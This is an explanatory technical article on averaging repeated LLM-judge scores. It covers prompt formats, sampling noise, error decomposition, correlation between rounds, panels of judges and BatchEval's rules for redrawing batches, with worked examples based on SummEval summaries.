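# Repeated LLM judging with varied reference sets

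## What a repeated judging scheme consists of

A language model judge is a large language model prompted to grade text. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, supply training signals for other models, and mark summaries, answers and essays, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. An influential early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

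An LLM judge can give the same text a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, so many users run it several times and average the scores. Repeated judging with varied reference sets also changes the comparison material in the prompt on each run. This material can be other texts awaiting a score, examples already scored, or a rival text to judge it against.

### Formats of judging

The item is the text that the judge scores, and the criterion is the written standard in the prompt. In the simplest format, pointwise judging, the prompt contains one item. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides such a prompt into a task description, the criterion with its scale, the item, and a sentence asking for the rating.

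In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two items and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected direct comparison to pick up differences that are missed when each item is scored separately, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 summaries make 4,950 pairs. A forced choice can also make a small difference look large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI judges pairs of good answers whose average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, and the judges still picked winners.

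The remaining format puts several items into one prompt and asks the judge to score or rank them all. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this listwise judging and lists it alongside pointwise and pairwise judging. It is also called batching, but *The Prompt Report* (2024) distinguishes it from what engineers call by the same name, which is running many separate prompts through the hardware at once. Scoring several items in one prompt saves calls, but the same survey, citing a 2023 study, warns that it often lowers quality.

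### Why the same prompt returns different scores

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number for every token it could write next, converts the numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Engineers call this sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If *z*ᵢ is the number for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

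*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a judge at *T* = 1 gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.30, a 4 with probability 0.60 and a 5 with probability 0.10. At *T* = 0.5, the same underlying numbers produce probabilities of about 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02, and as *T* approaches 0, the probability of a 4 approaches 1. A judge that writes its reasoning before the score also samples every word of that reasoning, and different reasoning can lead to a different score.

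Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still return differing text at that setting. Some newer models don't let users control the temperature at all. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any value the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

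A judge's verdicts can vary widely between repeats. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models score each response ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. Yagubyan repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. On one question the figure was 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the differences may come from the order rather than from sampling.

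*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) treats the judge as a distribution over scores. Each call is one draw, and the mean of *k* independent draws estimates the mean of the distribution. Averaging more draws makes this estimate more precise, because its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. For the summary above, the mean is 3.8, which no single whole-number score can express.

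Lail and Markham tested this on RewardBench 2, a set of questions that each come with four candidate answers. The judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 and passes a question only if the correct answer scores strictly highest. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy was 71.7% with one call per answer and 81.5% with the mean of eight calls, and three calls were enough for most of the gain. At temperature 0, eight calls raised accuracy less, from 72.5% to 77.1%. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties, which count as failures in this test. Averages can take fractional values, and the share of tied questions fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

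Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found smaller gains in *Rating Roulette*, where they asked three judge models whether summaries were factually consistent with the source articles. A majority vote over three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

The average of repeated scores for the same prompt converges on the judge's mean score for that prompt. If the judge's mean for a summary is 3.8 and people would give it a 2.5, the average of a thousand calls will still be close to 3.8.

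### One hundred summaries, five rounds

For example, a judge might score 100 news summaries for coherence five times. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides human scores from 1 to 5 for the summaries that 16 systems produced of 100 news articles, so the summaries from any one system can serve as the 100 items. The criterion is the paper's definition of coherence, "the collective quality of all sentences", and its explanation that a summary should build up an account of its topic sentence by sentence, not just collect related facts.

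In the first version of the scheme, every prompt is criterion-only. *SCALES* (2026) reproduces one for this task. The prompt contains the definition, the article, one summary and a line asking for only the score. A round is one pass in which the judge scores every item once, so a round takes 100 calls and five rounds take 500. Summary 17, for example, gets five scores from the same prompt, and the user averages them.

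In the second version, the user shuffles the 100 summaries into ten batches of ten. Each prompt now contains the criterion, stated once, ten articles with their summaries, and a request for ten scores. The nine summaries that share a prompt with summary 17 are its companions. The user reshuffles before each new round, a procedure that Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested in *BatchEval*. Five rounds now take 50 calls, each much longer than before, and summary 17 still gets five scores. If the shuffling is random, summary 17 will have had, on average, about 38 of the other 99 summaries as companions by the end. If the user had kept the first batches, it would have had the same nine companions in every round.

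The reference set is everything else in the prompt that the judge can compare with the item. It can consist of companions, exemplars or an anchor. An exemplar is an example shown with its score. In the first round, the user might precede summary 17 with a summary that experts rated 2, and in the second round with a different scored summary. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes such examples as a way to calibrate the judge. An anchor is used in pairwise judging. It is one fixed summary that the judge compares with each of the 100 items, deciding which of the two is more coherent. The user may choose a new anchor for the next round.

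Human graders often work with reference sets too. The people who scored SummEval's summaries saw five at a time alongside the article, one of which was always the reference summary that came with it. The software shuffled the grouping and order for each rater. A criterion-only judge, which has nothing to compare a summary with, therefore has to reproduce scores that people reached partly by comparison.

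### Two meanings of "reference"

In this literature, "reference" can mean either a correct answer or a rival answer used for comparison. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, distinguish the two in their notation. A judge *J* computes *J*(*a*) when it scores answer *a* alone, *J*(*a*, *r*) when it also has a correct answer *r* to check against, and *J*(*a*, *b*) when it has a rival answer *b*. The judge can use *r* to check facts, while *b* gives it an idea of what better and worse answers look like and may itself be wrong or badly written.

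Facts in the prompt can change a score a great deal. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced that to 3 of 20. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also reports the effect of a false solution. The judge's average fractional error in marking physics answers was about 0.19 with no solution, 0.11 with a correct one and about 0.36 with a false one.

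Here we consider reference sets used for comparison, where no single choice of companion or anchor is the right one and trying several is useful. Varying a correct answer between rounds would make little sense, since the facts don't change.

One prompt can include both kinds of reference. The automatic test in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave the judge a model-written reference answer for checking facts, along with two answers to compare. One of the two always came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, and served as an anchor. SummEval's reference summaries are better understood as a common point of comparison than as correct answers, because experts gave them an average of only 3.26 for coherence, well below the 4.18 of the best system.

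### Checking a judge against people

The usual test of a judge is to collect human scores for the same items and see how well the two sets agree. Pearson correlation measures agreement in values. If *x*ᵢ is the human score of item *i*, *y*ᵢ the judge's score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the two averages, then

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, around 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman correlation measures agreement in order, using the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. Suppose people give four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 5.0. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is 0.88 because the judge's first three scores are so close together. Neither measure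 changes if the judge scores everything exactly one point too high. The average size of the error would show this, so it is also worth checking when the scores themselves need to be right, such as for a pass mark.

Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge favours the same item as people or another trusted source. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. When Girrbach and colleagues compared pointwise scores with preferences recorded from GPT-4, one 70-billion-parameter Llama judge agreed on 50.1% of pairs if ties counted as misses and 92.6% if they counted as hits.

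These measures help show how much harm sampling noise does. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five runs of a judge on each of 30 responses. The typical spread of an item's scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the Spearman correlation between the average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88. The responses came from three widely separated levels, so their order was easy to preserve. Still, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that agreement with human scores was largely unchanged between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Noise probably does the most damage when items are close in quality, as in Lail and Markham's four-way contests, and in many other settings most of the disagreement with people has other causes.

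Judges can agree closely on which of several systems is best but much less on single texts, so it also matters which of these the user correlates. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found high agreement between judges on the ranking of models, but item-level Pearson correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. For the running example, the relevant figure is the correlation across the 100 summaries.

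Haldar and Hockenmaier object to both correlation and accuracy because neither corrects for chance agreement. If two raters each independently choose "yes" over "no" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The human scores are also imperfect by this measure. SummEval's three experts reached only 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 after a second, in which they could see each other's scores, and coherence remained one of the two criteria they disagreed on most. A low correlation with human scores may therefore be partly due to those scores being unreliable.

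### The choices a user faces

Before running the 100 summaries through five rounds, the user has to decide what will change between rounds: the companions, the exemplars, the anchor, or only the order of the texts. The user also has to decide how to form the sets. Batches can be random or deliberately mix strong and weak summaries, and larger batches allow more summaries to appear together but make the prompts longer. The five scores for each summary then have to be combined into one. A plain mean treats a 4 earned among weak companions the same as a 4 earned among strong ones, and the user may want to correct for that before averaging.

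The last choice is how to test whether any of this helped, which requires human scores for at least some of the items and a fair baseline. Comparing redrawn batches with five criterion-only rounds is not enough, because the redrawn batches both add companion items and change them between rounds. A third run that keeps the same batches in all five rounds separates the two effects.

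## Why repeated scores share their errors

A judge that scores a summary too high in one round usually scores it too high in the next. The same model reads the same text against the same criterion, so most of what caused the first error is still present. Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies between rounds but not the part that repeats. The value of extra rounds, and of changing the reference set between them, depends on how large each part is.

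### Three parts of an error

Let *y* be the score an item ought to receive, which in practice means the average human score, and let *s*ₜ be the judge's score in round *t*. Then

*s*ₜ = *y* + *b* + *c*ₜ + *e*ₜ

The shared error *b* is the gap between *y* and the judge's average score for the item over all reference sets and all repeated calls. A judge might give a fluent but disorganised summary a 4 whatever else the prompt contains. The context error *c*ₜ is the further shift caused by that round's reference set or its order. Summary 17 might score half a point higher alongside weak references and half a point lower alongside strong ones. The call noise *e*ₜ is the part of the score that changes when the user runs the identical prompt again. Because *b* already accounts for the judge's average, *c* and *e* each average zero over many draws. Their variances are σc² and σe².

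The average of *N* rounds has an error of *b* plus the average context error plus the average call noise. Squaring this sum produces three squares and three cross products. If the draws are independent, the cross products have an expected value of zero and only the squares remain. The call noise contributes σe²/*N*, because independent noise averages out. The contribution of the context error depends on what the user does. With the same reference set in every round, *c* is the same number each time and averaging doesn't touch it:

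Expected squared error, fixed set = *b*² + σc² + σe²/*N*

If the user draws a new reference set independently for each round, the context errors average out along with the noise:

Expected squared error, redrawn sets = *b*² + (σc² + σe²)/*N*

Redrawing therefore saves σc²(1 − 1/*N*). This is nothing for a single round and approaches σc² as the rounds accumulate.

Suppose that *b* is 0.6 points for summary 17, σc² is 0.16 and σe² is 0.25. A single score then has an expected squared error of 0.77. Averaging five rounds reduces it to 0.57 with the same companions and 0.44 with redrawn companions. Averaging a thousand rounds reduces it to 0.52 with the same companions and 0.36 with redrawn companions. The remaining 0.36 comes from *b*, which all the scores share.

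Some errors that a user might not expect end up in *b*. Every batch comes from the same pool of 100 summaries. If the whole pool is weak, and the judge gives a summary a higher score when the others in its batch are weak, scores will be too high in every round, however often the user reshuffles. Mistakes in the human scores also count as shared error, since the user compares every round with the same human average. If people overrated an item by half a point, the judge will appear to underrate it by half a point in all five rounds.

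### When companions improve on a criterion-only prompt

A criterion-only prompt has no companions to vary and so no context error from that source. Call its shared error *b*₀ and its noise variance σ₀², and call those of the batched prompt *b*₁ and σ₁². After *N* rounds, the redrawn batches have the lower expected error only if

*b*₁² + (σc² + σ₁²)/*N* < *b*₀² + σ₀²/*N*

Because σc² can't be negative, the batched prompt can be more accurate than the criterion-only prompt only if it has a smaller shared error or less call noise. Redrawing the companions removes only error that the companions introduced, which the criterion-only prompt never had. With the figures above, and with *b* and the call noise equal in both formats, five criterion-only rounds have an expected squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for five redrawn batches. If seeing companions lowers the shared error from 0.6 to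 0.4, the expected squared error of the redrawn batches falls to 0.24. As *N* grows, the noise terms approach zero and only the two shared errors matter.

Scoring a solution alongside others can greatly reduce the error that repeated scores share. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had language models score their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. One problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The possible products are 576 and 1/576, and many of the model's solutions missed the smaller one by assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the judge scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 calls, with a mean of 9.95. When it scored the same solution alongside three others drawn at random, it gave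 a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 calls, with a mean of 2.60. The scores given to the solution alone were almost perfectly consistent, so repeating them could not have exposed the mistake.

In the one grouped call that the paper reproduces, a companion had reached 1/576. The judge compared the final answers, checked whether the numbers had to exceed 1, and found that they didn't. Of the model's 128 solutions to this problem, 45 were correct, so three random companions include at least one correct solution about 73% of the time. Here a companion can give the judge much of the help that a correct answer in the prompt would. A judge of coherence gets less of this help, because a well-organised companion may show what a 5 looks like, but nothing in it proves that summary 17 is disorganised.

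The example is a single problem chosen as an illustration, but the averages show the same pattern. On both the mathematics and the programming benchmark, Buvanesh and colleagues found more systematic ranking error when the judge scored solutions alone than when it scored them in groups. On the programming problems, however, groups of eight had more systematic error than smaller groups, possibly because comparing so many programs in one prompt is harder.

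### Correlation between rounds

A single score can't be separated into *b*, *c* and *e*. But a user who has human scores for a set of items can subtract them from the judge's scores in two rounds and measure how strongly the two rounds' errors correlate across items. This error correlation, ρ, determines how much averaging can help.

Suppose the errors in each round have variance σ² across items and every pair of rounds has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *N* errors is made up of *N* variances, each equal to σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

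σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

More rounds shrink the second term and leave the first alone, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Independent rounds would give σ²/*N*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the number of independent rounds gives the effective number of rounds:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | Share of variance left after 5 rounds | Effective number of rounds | Limit with unlimited rounds |
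|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.57 | 10 |

When the errors in different rounds have a correlation of 0.9, five rounds give little more information than one. Even at a correlation of 0.5, no number of rounds gives more information than two independent rounds would.

The three-part model explains where ρ comes from. The covariance between two rounds consists of whatever error they have in common. With redrawn sets this is only the shared error, and with a fixed set it also includes the context error. If σb² is the variance of *b* across items, then

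ρ, redrawn sets = σb² / (σb² + σc² + σe²)

ρ, fixed set = (σb² + σc²) / (σb² + σc² + σe²)

If the shared errors of the 100 summaries average zero and have a variance of 0.36, and the other two variances are as before, the correlation is 0.68 with fixed companions and 0.47 with redrawn ones. Five rounds are then worth 1.4 independent rounds with fixed companions and 1.7 with redrawn ones.

A low ρ doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because an error that is the same for every item affects neither ρ nor the correlation with human scores. Making each round noisier also lowers ρ, since it increases the denominator without changing the shared error.

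### Why more varied scores need not be better

Research on ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions a user combines, has long held that the members should be diverse. The usual mathematical argument is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If *s̄* is the average of the *N* scores, then

(*s̄* − *y*)² = (1/*N*) Σ(*s*ₜ − *y*)² − (1/*N*) Σ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus the variance among the scores. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013) give a short proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*. They write each individual error *s*ₜ − *y* as (*s̄* − *y*) + (*s*ₜ − *s̄*), square it, and average over the rounds. The cross term is zero because the deviations *s*ₜ − *s̄* average to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

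The identity subtracts the variance, so more varied scores have a more accurate average, but only if the average individual error stays the same. Yuan and colleagues rely on this condition in *BatchEval* when they use the identity to argue for changing the batches. A change that spreads the scores out usually affects the average individual error too.

Suppose the true value is 3. If three rounds return 4, 4 and 4, their average squared error is 1 and their variance is 0, so the squared error of their mean is 1. If they return 3, 4 and 5, the variance rises to 2/3, but the average squared error rises to 5/3, so the squared error of the mean is still 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. The added variance doesn't reduce the error because the mean is still 4. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 have the same variance, but their mean is 3, so its error is zero.

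Adding independent noise to every round makes the average score less accurate. If the noise has variance τ², the average individual error rises by τ², but the expected variance among the scores rises by only τ²(1 − 1/*N*), so the expected error of the average rises by τ²/*N*. In the running example, adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to each redrawn round would lower ρ from 0.47 to 0.28 and raise the effective number of rounds from 1.7 to 2.3, but it would also increase the expected squared error from 0.44 to 0.54. The effective number of rounds measures how much averaging improves on a single round, so it can rise when single rounds get worse. A higher temperature can have this effect if it spreads the judge's scores without moving their mean closer to the human score.

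In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend the identity to many other measures of error and give the same warning that greater diversity reduces the expected error only when the bias and variance of the individual members stay fixed. In one experiment, they compared a combination of small neural networks that classify images of digits with a combination of larger ones. The small networks disagreed with each other more, but the larger ones performed better together because each was more accurate individually.

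They also show that an ensemble whose members all have the same expected prediction has exactly the same bias as a single member. Randomly redrawn rounds of one judge meet this condition, because each round's score comes from the same distribution. If the user deliberately gives an item strong companions in one round and weak ones in another, the rounds have different expected scores, and the opposite shifts can cancel more reliably than they would by chance. This still reduces only context error and leaves *b* unchanged.

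The identity concerns the squared error of a mean, so it doesn't carry over to majority votes. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on a vote depends on the correct answer and can be harmful. If a judge is right about a particular pair of summaries 40% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right only 32% of the time.

### What repetition achieves in practice

A judge can be highly repeatable and still wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. If the user always presents the answers in the same order, this bias recurs in every round, so averaging the scores doesn't remove it.

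Other judges are noisy. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in pointwise scores to the judge's own inconsistency, although the answers in that experiment were closely matched, so there was little true variation between them. Yagubyan also estimates that 100 single comparisons would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes, and that a majority of 11 votes would cut this to about 5. Both estimates are based on how often a verdict differs from the judge's own most common verdict, so they exclude errors that the judge makes nearly every time.

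Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation directly. They sampled several votes from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes are worth at most 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and about 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, so it judged about eight more pairs correctly with five votes than with one.

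This judge is unusual because it was right less than half the time (0.463). A majority of five independent votes with that accuracy would have been right only about 43% of the time. Its scores therefore show how little the extra votes changed, but not that correlation made the judge less accurate.

Better evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' predictions of every jury's accuracy. When they treated the votes as independent, the median error was 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another set of pairs, PandaLM. They then used a model in which each pair has its own probability of a correct vote. When ρ is close to 1, nearly all of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets some pairs right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. This model reduced the median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent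 votes would be right 84% of the time. The model instead predicts 70.6% when ρ is 0.7 and 70.0% when ρ is 0.95.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the 9.8 points that Lail and Markham gained on RewardBench 2 by averaging eight draws, but the treatment of ties explains part of the difference. The test counts ties as wrong, and they fell by 15.9 points, more than accuracy rose. Failures in which a wrong answer scored highest outright must therefore have risen from 7.9% of questions to 14.0%. Averaging broke many ties, and for every three that it broke in favour of the correct answer, it broke roughly two in favour of a wrong one.

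The size of the gain thus depends on how ties are scored. If each tie had counted as half a point, the average score from a coin toss between the correct answer and one wrong answer, accuracy would have risen from 81.9% to 83.8%. Half a point is too generous when three or four answers tie, or when the correct answer isn't among those tied, so the judge's ranking probably improved by between two and ten percentage points.

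The two experiments also use the judge differently. In one, the judge votes between two answers, and more votes change the result only when it is close to evenly divided. In the other, it gives whole-number scores, and averaging them can recover differences that a single score hides. If the judge's mean is 8.3 for one answer and 8.1 for another, both will usually get an 8, but over many calls the first will get more 9s. In Lail and Markham's data, the scores for a single answer typically varied by only about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, yet that was enough to separate many answers that had tied. Lail and Markham describe the gains as "noise control, not new judgment". The gains were larger for weaker judges, at 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano.

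Much of the shared error may not matter when the judge is picking the best of four answers to a question. If it scores all four a point too high, their order doesn't change. Shared error affects the order only when it differs between the answers being compared. Averaging repeated scores can therefore pick the winner more reliably even when their errors are highly correlated.

Buvanesh and colleagues describe how averaging a judge's scores affects its comparison of a correct and an incorrect solution. Let *p* be the probability that the incorrect solution's average score is at least as high as the correct one's. They split *p* into a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). More rounds bring each average closer to the judge's mean for that solution, so *p* falls towards 0 if the correct solution has the higher mean and rises towards 1 if the incorrect one does. In the second case,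 the judge gets the pair wrong more consistently. Repetition helps overall when the correct solution has the higher mean in most of the doubtful pairs, which was evidently the case for most of the broken ties on RewardBench 2.

Each further round then removes less error. Buvanesh and colleagues tested two models on three benchmarks, with solutions scored in groups of four and the groups redrawn at random each round. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Going from 10 rounds to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by no more than 8%. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error. Scoring each solution alongside different ones in each round therefore did not remove the bias.

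### Panels of different judges

Replacing one repeated judge with several from different companies still leaves shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each item pairs two statements, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label is the majority choice of 100 people. On the 1,000 items of the main dataset, the average error correlation between judges was 0.391. Putting this into the formula for effective rounds, with judges in place of rounds, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would give more than about 2.6.

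All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A user needs human labels to identify the best judge, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge without them. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and even methods that learned their weights from correct labels closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

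Some of the shared mistakes may come from ambiguous items, where the majority label is debatable. But grouping items by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main dataset. By a similar calculation, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across the three datasets.

Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, and the panel remained at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered the figure to 1.94. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the experiment didn't test whether errors would become less alike if each vote came from a different prompt, which is closer to what varied reference sets do.

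The pattern appears in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a task closer to scoring, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, any number of models would provide no more information than about 1.5 independent ones.

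A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Jev and the LLM judges also gave lower scores than people did, on average, in six of the seven sets of graded ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the people may have followed rating conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Judges that work from the same incomplete criterion could easily share such an error, whichever company made them.

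A panel does remove the errors particular to one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives the variance of a benchmark score when a user samples some judges from a larger panel. Sampling more answers reduces the random noise but not the error from the choice of judges. That error shrinks only as the user adds different judges, and it vanishes when the whole panel takes part. The derivation defines each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so the formula excludes any mistake the whole panel shares.

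Using a better judge can reduce the shared error. Buvanesh and colleagues compared scores from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on its own solutions with scores from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B. After 20 rounds, the ranking error was lower with the stronger judge, at 0.07 instead of 0.17 on the mathematics problems and 0.13 instead of 0.23 on the programming problems. Another judge, Gemma-4-E4B, had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B on the programming problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Gemma was right on slightly more than half of these, so even judges of similar quality make some different errors, which a panel could average out.

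## Redrawing the batch after every round

Researchers were scoring several texts in one prompt before anyone proposed changing which texts were grouped together. *The Prompt Report* lists studies from 2023 that scored items together to save money and computing time. Yuan and colleagues first posted their method, BatchEval, in December 2023. They instead wanted the judge to compare texts with one another, as human raters do, and to see each text alongside different ones in every round.

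### The procedure

BatchEval works like the batched version of the running example. The user starts with random batches, redraws them after every round and averages each item's scores at the end. The prompt also describes each point on the scale and tells the judge to compare the items carefully. The judge first writes a brief analysis of all ten items without scoring them, then lists their scores.

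The judge analyses all ten summaries before scoring any of them. A language model writes in one direction, so if it analysed and scored them one by one, it would fix the first summary's score before writing anything about the other nine.

Yuan and colleagues used five rounds, batches of ten and a temperature of 0.2. At that low temperature, much of the variation between rounds has to come from changing the other items in each batch. When they tried temperatures from 0 to 1, the five-round results stayed fairly stable.

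The judge can also give decimal scores. Suppose people rate two texts 1.8 and 2.2. A judge that scores each text alone may give both a 2, because both fit the description of that score. If the texts share a batch, the judge can compare them and use decimals to score one slightly higher.

### Three ways to redraw

Yuan and colleagues compared three rules for forming the next round's batches. The random rule reshuffles the items. The similar-quality rule sorts the items by their scores in the previous round and cuts the sorted list into consecutive groups, so the ten best summaries form one batch and the ten worst another. They hoped this would help the judge distinguish more finely between items of similar quality.

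The mixed-quality rule, which became their default, spreads the strong and weak items across the batches. It sorts the items and cuts the list into as many bands as there are places in a batch. The first batch takes the first item of every band, the second batch takes the second item of every band, and so on. With nine items and batches of three, the bands are ranks 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the two score-based rules produce these batches:

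| Rule | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Mixed quality | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |

With 100 summaries, one mixed-quality batch contains the summaries ranked 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91, and the next contains those ranked 2, 12, 22 and so on. Each batch has one summary from each tenth of the ranking.

In an extreme case, a judge might ignore the criterion and always give the best item in a batch of three a 5, the middle one a 3 and the worst a 1. If each batch contains items of similar quality, the third-best item overall gets a 1 and the seventh-best gets a 5. Sorting by these scores then puts the best, fourth-best and seventh-best items together, so in the next round the seventh-best gets a 1, while the third-best, now batched with weaker items, gets a 5. The scores swing back and forth, and after two rounds the two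 items have the same average.

In mixed-quality batches, the same judge gives the top three items a 5, the middle three a 3 and the bottom three a 1. This gets the broad order right immediately, but the judge never separates ranks 1, 2 and 3 because they are never in the same batch. A real judge also uses the criterion, so it can still tell them apart to some extent. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the argument for decimals, which relies on close competitors sharing a batch. With 100 summaries, any two in the same mixed-quality batch were at least ten places apart in the ranking used to form it.

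### When the same companions return

Only the first set of batches is random. After that, the mixed-quality rule, as published, uses the ranking alone to determine which items share a prompt, so if two successive rankings are the same, the batches repeat.

Changes in the ranking don't always mix the batches. Call the nine items A to I, from best to worst. Taking every third item gives the batches ADG, BEH and CFI. If C and D swap places, they also swap batches, but B, E and H stay together. If the judge moves I from last place to first, all the other items drop one rank. The new batches are ICF, ADG and BEH, the same three groups as before.

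The cost of repeated companions follows from the error model in the previous section. Suppose the ranking settles after the first round. An item then has one random set of companions in round 1 and one mixed-quality set in rounds 2 to 5. In the running example it meets at most 18 other summaries, compared with about 38 under random redrawing. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the context errors from the two sets, the average context error over five rounds is (*c*₁ + 4*c*₂)/5. When both have variance σc² and are independent, its expected square is

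(1 + 16)σc² / 25 = 0.68σc²

Independent redrawing would leave 0.2σc², and a fixed batch would leave all of σc². With the earlier figures for summary 17, the expected squared error would be about 0.52 for the settled ranking, 0.44 for independent redrawing and 0.57 for a fixed batch.

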